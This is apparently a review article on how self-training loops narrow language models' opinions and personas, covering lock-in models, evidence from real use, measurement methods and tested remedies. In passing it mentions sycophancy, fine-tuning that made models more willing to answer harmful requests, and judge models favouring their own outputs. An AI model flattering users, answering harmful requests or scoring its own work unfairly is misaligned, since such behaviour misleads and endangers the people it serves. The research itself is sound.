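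Their mathematical model describes people trying to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how much the driver charge would reduce traffic. Each person collects some evidence and tells the AI model their estimate. The model combines everyone's estimates and reports the result. The users treat this as independent evidence, although their own estimates went into it, so they count the same evidence twice. The group locks in to a false belief if:

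number of users × model's trust in each user × each user's trust in the model > 1

A trust of 1 means giving someone's belief as much weight as one's own, and a trust of 0.1 means giving their stated certainty a tenth of its weight. With 100 users, lock-in occurs if both kinds of trust are above 0.1. The recycled evidence then multiplies every round, while new evidence adds only a fixed amount, so it never corrects early errors. Below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the correct answer.

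Having millions of users may not make the condition easy to meet, because trust may shrink as a group grows, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. If the model gives each of its n users a trust of 1/n, the condition holds only when each user's trust in the model is above 1, so lock-in happens only if people trust the model more than themselves. The proof also concerns questions with a correct answer, so it doesn't directly cover disagreements about values.

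The researchers also simulated the process with contested opinions from a Reddit debating forum. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people and an adviser they trusted. In each round, the adviser summarised everyone's views, and the people updated their own views in response. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, views on the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg began in two camps, with an overall average near 0.5, and ended close together at about 0.9.

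This simulation shows how lock-in could happen, but it is weak evidence about people. The same model played every participant, nobody received new evidence about the topic, and the instructions told the simulated people how much to trust the adviser. Beliefs changed only in the prompts, and no model was retrained. The move to an extreme is hard to attribute to the feedback loop alone, because an adviser that averaged the group's opinions would have stayed near the middle. GPT-4.1-Nano's own leanings may have contributed.

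Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between ChatGPT and 167,062 users over about a year. They extracted the concepts in the users' messages and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. Their main measure of diversity is high when two randomly chosen concepts share only a very broad category. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

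The evidence is mixed. Diversity fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward all three times a new version of one of these models replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences between them, new versions appeared to reduce diversity on all six measures. Only two of these results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

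Other changes around the same dates could explain the downward turns. For example, a new version may be better at some tasks and worse at others, which would change what people use it for. The researchers say they don't know why the drops occurred and describe the evidence as preliminary. The measure also tracks which subjects people raise, not which sides they take, so users could discuss fewer moral questions while disagreeing about them as much as before.

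Users can also affect the training data by using a model less. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) simulated a loop in which people whom a model served badly asked it fewer questions, so later training sets contained less data from them. In three tasks, the loop increased what the paper calls preference bias but decreased disparate bias. Whether a model appears to become more biased in such a loop can therefore depend on which kind of bias a developer measures.

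### The missing filter test

None of these experiments compared the stances or personas of models trained in the same loop with and without a lexical novelty filter, so they can't show how much narrowing a filter hides, causes or prevents. Such a test may exist elsewhere. Proskurina and colleagues list filtering among the choices that could substantially change their findings.

A filter would probably have affected some loops more than others. In the biography experiment, every text began with a different human-written opening, so few pairs would have shared enough words for a filter to reject one. In the DPO experiments, the prompts came from a fixed collection, so there were no new instructions to screen, and the answers were becoming less predictable anyway. A filter might have made more difference to the lucky model that ended up writing mostly emojis, because rejecting near-identical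 answers could have stopped the persona from taking over.

A filter also makes the dataset smaller, which could change the outcome by itself. The *Self-Instruct* filter discarded 58% of instructions. At that rate, about 30 of 70 self-written examples would remain, and Roe and colleagues found that traits were most unpredictable with datasets of about that size. Comparing the filter with random deletion would therefore matter even more in a loop than in a single round. Researchers would also need many repeated runs, because changing the random seed often turned amplification into decay.

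## How can hidden narrowing be detected and limited?

A developer can check a self-training loop for hidden narrowing by asking the model the same questions after every round and counting the sides it takes. The check has five steps:

1. Before training starts, the developer fixes a set of prompts, some on contested questions and some on everyday matters, and keeps them out of the training data.
2. The developer samples answers from the starting model, and from the model after each round, with identical settings.
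3. The developer scores wording, meaning, stance and persona separately.
4. The developer compares each round's generated text before and after the filter, and works out how much of each stance the filter accepted.
5. The developer judges the results against a reference distribution chosen before training.

### Fixing the prompts and settings

The test prompts should include contested questions, which reveal the model's stances, and everyday requests, such as a recipe or a letter to a landlord, which reveal changes of tone that a political question might not bring out. Some prompts should also mention what the user believes, because neutral questions can miss sycophancy. Choosing the prompts in advance keeps the developer from later picking the ones on which the model looks balanced.

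Small changes in a question's wording can change how often models give the same answer. In Parikh's census of one-word answers, 30% of the answers to "Name a gemstone" were "diamond". When a rerun on some of the same models asked for "a precious stone", 88% were "diamond". A developer who reworded a question between rounds could mistake such a difference for narrowing.

Settings have a similar effect. Parikh tested 25 models whose written reasoning before an answer can be turned off, and 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. Requesting the same settings isn't always enough, since 47 of the 105 models in the census did not apply a requested temperature of 0. Developers can avoid this problem by running the model's weights directly. Each request also needs its own random seed, because answers that share random numbers can repeat the same phrases.

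An unchanged model still gives slightly different answers each time, so the developer should sample the starting model twice and treat the difference between the two samples as the noise level. Parikh used a similar baseline when comparing answers that 41 models gave in July with their answers in September and October. The two periods differed by 0.031 bits per question on a standard measure of the distance between distributions. Two random halves of the same data differed by 0.028 bits, so there was little sign of real change.

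### Scoring four things separately

A single diversity score can hide what has changed. In a pilot for the census, an embedding measure identified ERNIE 4.5 as the clearest outlier in content, but most of the distance came from the length and formatting of its answers. When Parikh limited every model to one-word answers, ERNIE's choices were more conventional than most models'.

The developer can measure variety in wording by counting distinct phrases in samples of equal length. The Vendi Score can measure variety in meaning if every sample has the same number of answers. The stance record should give the shares of support, neutral, oppose and refusal for each question, along with the effective number of stances. To track persona, the developer can combine a judge model's trait ratings with measures such as hedge frequency and sentence length. A person should also check some of the labels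 from every round, in case the model's changing tone has started causing classifier errors.

Hidden narrowing appears in these records when the variety of wording holds steady or rises while the effective number of stances falls or the tones become more alike. If the average stance moves but the effective number of stances stays the same, the model's opinions have shifted without narrowing.

### Locating the cause

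Developers can find where a change came from by counting stances before the filter, after it and in the next model's answers. Suppose 70% of the generated answers favour the driver charge. If the share is 79% both after filtering and in the next model's answers, the filter caused the rise. If the share is still 70% after filtering but 76% in the next model's answers, the change came from training or from how the developer sampled the new model.

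The developer can compare the filter's acceptance rates for the two sides to confirm whether it favoured one. When the model writes its own instructions, the developer should also record which subjects the filter keeps, because the questions can become one-sided even if the answers to each question stay balanced.

### Choosing a reference

The starting model's answers are the natural reference for deciding whether the loop changed anything. Deciding whether the starting model was already one-sided requires a second reference, such as a poll. The developer should name both before training, because different references can lead to different conclusions.

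In an example from outside politics, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026, *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*) used nine kinds of prompt to generate search queries for a British car-sales website, then trained a parser on each set to turn queries into search filters. The parsers' accuracy correlated strongly (0.92) with how close their training queries were to ones people had written from scenario cards, but the correlation with closeness to real customers' searches was only 0.35 and not statistically significant. The parsers' test consisted mostly of queries written from the cards, and real searches were much shorter, with a median of three words.

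### How many answers are enough?

Suppose 70% of the starting model's answers on a topic favour one side, and the developer wants to know whether that share has risen. A common standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real change of a chosen size. The second figure is called the power of the test. The number of independent answers needed from each model is approximately:

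n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and 7.85 comes from the chosen false-alarm rate and power. For a rise from 70% to 75%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,250.

| Rise from 70% to | Independent answers per round |
|---|---|
| 75% | About 1,250 |
| 80% | About 290 |
| 84% | About 140 |
| 90% | About 60 |

In the toy model of sharpening, support rose from 70% to 74% after one round and to 84% after three. Detecting the rise from 70% to 74% would take almost 2,000 answers per round, but the rise from 70% to 84% would take only about 140. A small check can therefore miss narrowing at first and still catch it a few rounds later.

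These figures assume independent answers, and repeated answers to one prompt are not independent. Suppose a topic has 25 questions and the model always takes the same side on each. Asking every question 50 times gives 1,250 answers but only 25 pieces of information about the topic, because the other 49 answers to a question just repeat the first. Most models vary a little more than that, and the effective number of independent answers is:

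effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of answers and m is the number per question. The correlation ρ is 0 if two answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if they always agree. With a correlation of 0.5, 1,250 answers count as about 49 independent ones if they come from 25 questions, and about 227 if they come from 125. A question never counts as more than 1/ρ independent answers, or two here, however often the developer repeats it. Reworded versions of a question have the same problem, though usually to a lesser degree.

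Asking the same questions in every round recovers some of the lost precision. The developer can calculate the change for each question and average the changes, which cancels out lasting differences between questions. But the model's answers may change on some questions and not on others, and only more questions can reduce the resulting uncertainty. To estimate this uncertainty, the developer can repeatedly draw a random selection of whole questions, with all their answers, and measure how much the average change varies. Parikh calculated the uncertainty of each model's score this way, resampling categories such as trees and cheeses.

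If a single training run drifts towards support, 10,000 answers from it will measure the drift precisely, but only more runs can show whether the drift recurs. Checking many topics also produces false alarms. With 11 topics and five rounds, a developer makes 55 comparisons and should expect two or three false alarms at the 5% level even if nothing has changed.

### Which remedies have been tested on values?

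Researchers have tested most of the proposed remedies on wording, skills or the content of stories. Only two of the six remedies in the table have much bearing on opinions or social bias.

| Remedy | Main costs | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Invented personas | Longer prompts and some unfaithful text | Wording, similarity of meaning, accuracy of a search parser |
| Several source models | Access to more models, possible damage to safeguards | Wording, meaning, fit to human text |
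| Selection by effect on the whole set | Extra training runs or repeated scoring | Skills, wording |
| Semantic annotations | Labelling the pretraining data | Content of stories, similarity of answers |
| Human text | Collecting and verifying it | Political lean and gender bias in small models, wording |
| Balancing by stance | Labelling, plus discarded or extra answers | Opinions in survey questions |

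Restarting from the original model can weaken a newly acquired trait, but it also restores any bias the original had. Another remedy is to measure novelty by skills, but this measure has no obvious equivalent for opinions.

### Prompting with invented personas

Many developers try to vary synthetic data by telling the model to write as different people. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, tested this with 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 invented people. They used both detailed and short descriptions. For example, they shortened the description of a public relations manager with particular expertise in influencers to "a PR manager". In some versions, they also asked the model for an answer about as long as a human one.

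The table shows their results for DeepSeek-V3. The compression ratio measures how much a compression program can shrink the text, so a lower ratio means less repetition. The similarity score uses embeddings, and a lower score means more variety.

| Prompt | Compression ratio | Ratio with length limit | Similarity | Similarity with length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.36 | 2.29 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
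| Short persona | 2.30 | 2.24 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Detailed persona | 2.27 | 2.20 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Personas made the wording slightly more varied, but a length limit alone did almost as much. Neither kind of persona made the answers less similar in meaning, as measured by embeddings. A developer who tracked only the compression ratio would have seen the gain in variety but not that it was limited to wording.

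Ventirozos and colleagues found a clearer benefit for their car searches, where adding personality traits to the prompt raised the parser's accuracy score by 1.1 to 2.1 points out of 100. Instructions about sentence form, such as asking for a question or a fragment, added the most variety in wording but also seemed to introduce more errors. Every parser failed on the same 927 synthetic queries, and a panel of three language models judged that 37% of these did not match the search they were meant to express. The share was 28% for prompts with personality traits alone and 38% to 42% for prompts with instructions about sentence form.

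The judges could check whether each of those queries was faithful to the known search it started from, but there is no equivalent check for an invented shopkeeper's opinions. Neither study measured stances. In survey experiments by Grief-Albert and colleagues, post-trained models answering as members of social groups roughly doubled the real differences between those groups, which is a reason for caution.

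Asking directly for originality has mixed results. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images. Among answers that a labelling model could classify, the most effective rewordings reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, and the labelling model was unable to classify twice as many answers. Parikh found that a request for an unusual fruit produced a new set of stock answers, with durian at 44% and rambutan at 34%. A request for an unusual opinion might likewise produce the same opinion each time.

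### Mixing several source models

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested whether training data from several models causes less narrowing than data from one. They generated new sets of answers to about 13,500 questions that already had human-written answers. In each single-source set, one Llama model answered every question. In the mixed sets, a Llama model answered a quarter of the questions and three models from other families answered the rest. They then fine-tuned Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on the different sets. Training a model on its own answers amounted to one round of self-training.

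Models trained on mixed data predicted human text better and kept more varied wording than models trained on single-source data. Differences in semantic diversity were not significant. The study didn't measure stances. Its mixed sets also differed in style and safety training as well as in source, so the benefit may not come from variety alone.

The mixed data also had a safety drawback. Fine-tuning generally made the models more likely to answer harmful requests. In the 70-billion-parameter model trained on mixed data, answers that were both harmful and well written became more common as the source models got larger. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that data from several large models may instill conflicting rules about what to refuse.

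Mixing answers from several models can add opinions only if the models disagree. If four models favour the driver charge in 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% of their answers, an equal mix will favour it in 82.5%, which is more one-sided than the most balanced model alone.

Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may add little variety. In their tests, the average similarity between two models' answers to the same prompt ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

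For a stricter comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues used answers to the same prompt that gave different ideas. These answers had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so the lower end of the range that Jiang and colleagues reported is roughly what different ideas would produce. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. But in one of the original tests, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8, so some of the convergence is real.

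Labels provide stronger evidence because they don't depend on embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 models write 50 metaphors each about time, and 81% of the answers compared time to a river. They point out that people also use this metaphor, and that without human answers to the same prompt, nobody can tell whether the models are unusually narrow.

Parikh makes a loose comparison with people, using the first answers that American undergraduates gave around 2004 when they listed members of a category. Across 14 categories, the most common answer was the usual choice of 75% of the models, compared with 34% of people. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. Models that avoided the most common answer also tended to agree on a second choice. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were mustard.

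These comparisons involve metaphors and single words, so models might still disagree more about politics. A developer can check by measuring each candidate model's stances before mixing, which is a better basis for choosing sources than the number of companies they come from.

### Selecting data by its effect on the whole set

Jiao and Xiong selected groups of training examples by training a model with and without each group and comparing its errors on a reference set. In one pretraining experiment, this method improved results on free-form tests by 16.9% over the starting model, compared with 6.3% for selecting groups by the average of their examples' individual scores and 4.7% for random selection. The three methods performed about equally well on multiple-choice tests, so a developer who used only those tests would have missed the difference.

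The advantage was less consistent than these averages suggest. Most of the lead over individual scoring came from one reading test. With groups twice as large, the gain was about 9%, compared with 7% for random selection. The method also takes a lot of compute because every group needs its own training run. Jiao and Xiong propose a check that requires less compute and identifies the groups whose individual scores are most likely to be misleading, so a developer can limit the extra training to those.

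Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, avoid the training runs by scoring each new item on how much it adds to the diversity of the existing collection:

contribution = diversity with the new item − diversity without it

They used this to generate requests for software agents that call tools, such as a request for a share price. A model trained on their data scored about seven points higher on a standard test than models trained on equally large datasets made by two earlier methods. Scoring gets slower as the collection grows. With about 2,000 examples, scoring an item took about as much compute as one call to a language model.

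Both studies measured skills, but the contribution formula could instead measure diversity by the effective number of stances. Suppose a collection has 90 answers in favour of the driver charge and ten against, which gives an effective number of 1.384. Another opposing answer would raise it to 1.411, while another favourable one would lower it to 1.381. Unlike a lexical filter's choices, these scores depend on how many answers already take each side. But if a developer always chose the answer with the highest contribution, the collection would move towards equal shares for every stance, whether or not that matched the chosen reference.

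### Training with semantic annotations

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* proposes a way to keep the variety a model learned in pretraining. Another model first labels the pretraining documents with short tags for features such as topic, location and sentiment. The new model learns to write tags and then text that fits them. During fine-tuning, it learns to respond to given tags but isn't trained to write them, so the examples don't directly teach it to prefer some tags over others. The finished model writes its own tags first and then an answer that fits them.

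In the largest model tested, with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. Average accuracy on standard tests was almost the same, at 62.3% compared with 62.4%. Both parts of the method were necessary. Variety fell most of the way back to the ordinary fine-tuning level when the model skipped the tags before answering, and it stayed low when the pretraining data had no tags.

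Another experiment limited the fine-tuning stories to between eight and 23 kinds of narrator, such as a hopeless romantic or a powerful leader. When the data had fewer kinds, ordinary fine-tuning led to fewer in the output, but with annotations the variety hardly changed. This is encouraging for preserving persona, although a story's narrator is different from an assistant's own manner.

Tagging the pretraining data took about three days on eight H100 processors, longer than the two days needed to pretrain the largest model. The same tags can be used for models of any size, but a developer can't add them to a model that has already finished pretraining without a lot more computation. The method also protects variety only in what the tags describe. If they give the topic but not the stance, a model could write about many subjects and take the same side on each. Adding a stance tag might help,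 but it would preserve whatever lean the pretraining data had. The paper didn't test the method on opinions.

### Adding human text

Human text can slow narrowing, but in the toy model even a 30% share limited the sharpening without stopping it. In the GPT-2 experiments, the model picked up the political lean of the human articles that the researchers kept, so choosing the human text also means choosing a reference distribution.

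Schaffelder and Gatt found that training on human text may also reduce a model's bias towards its own output in loops where it judges that output. They had models compare news summaries and measured how much more each model favoured its own summaries than those of other writers. For the smaller Llama model, this preference was 26 percentage points at first. It fell to 19 points after training on the model's own answers, 16 after training on mixed data, and about zero after training on human answers. For the larger model, training on human answers reduced the preference from 24 points to six. But it also made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, although the harmful answers were often of low quality.

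Verifying that people wrote the text may now be as hard as paying for it. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers from crowdworkers but didn't use it as a human baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

### Balancing by stance

The most direct remedy is to label the stance of each generated answer and keep the stances in chosen proportions. The best evidence comes from survey experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues, in which supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data corrected the political leans of all 11 Llama copies, while DPO did not. This was a single correction on multiple-choice questions, so it is uncertain whether balancing every round would keep free-form answers varied.

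Balancing requires deleting or generating more answers as the model becomes more one-sided. If 900 of 1,000 answers favour the driver charge, deleting answers to reach an even split leaves only 200. To build an evenly split set of 1,000 instead, a model that opposes the charge 10% of the time has to write about 5,000 answers to produce the 500 opposing ones. Relaxing the target to a 70–30 split would reduce the deletion, leaving about 333 of the original 1,000.

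Labelling errors also do more damage when one side is rare. Suppose the classifier mislabels 8% of the answers on each side. Among 900 favourable and 100 opposing answers, it labels 164 as opposing, but 72 of those favour the charge. If the developer matches them with 164 answers labelled favourable, the dataset looks evenly split, but only about 29% of it opposes the charge. Having people check the 164 answers labelled as opposing would correct most of this error with modest effort.

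The developer should balance the data after the lexical filter has run, because the filter can change the proportions. Balancing answers within each question is also better than balancing them across a whole topic. Otherwise the model could learn one fixed answer to half the questions and the opposite answer to the rest. Questions with a well-founded consensus don't need balancing. Because the labels cover only stance, a balanced dataset can still teach the model to argue both sides in the same voice.
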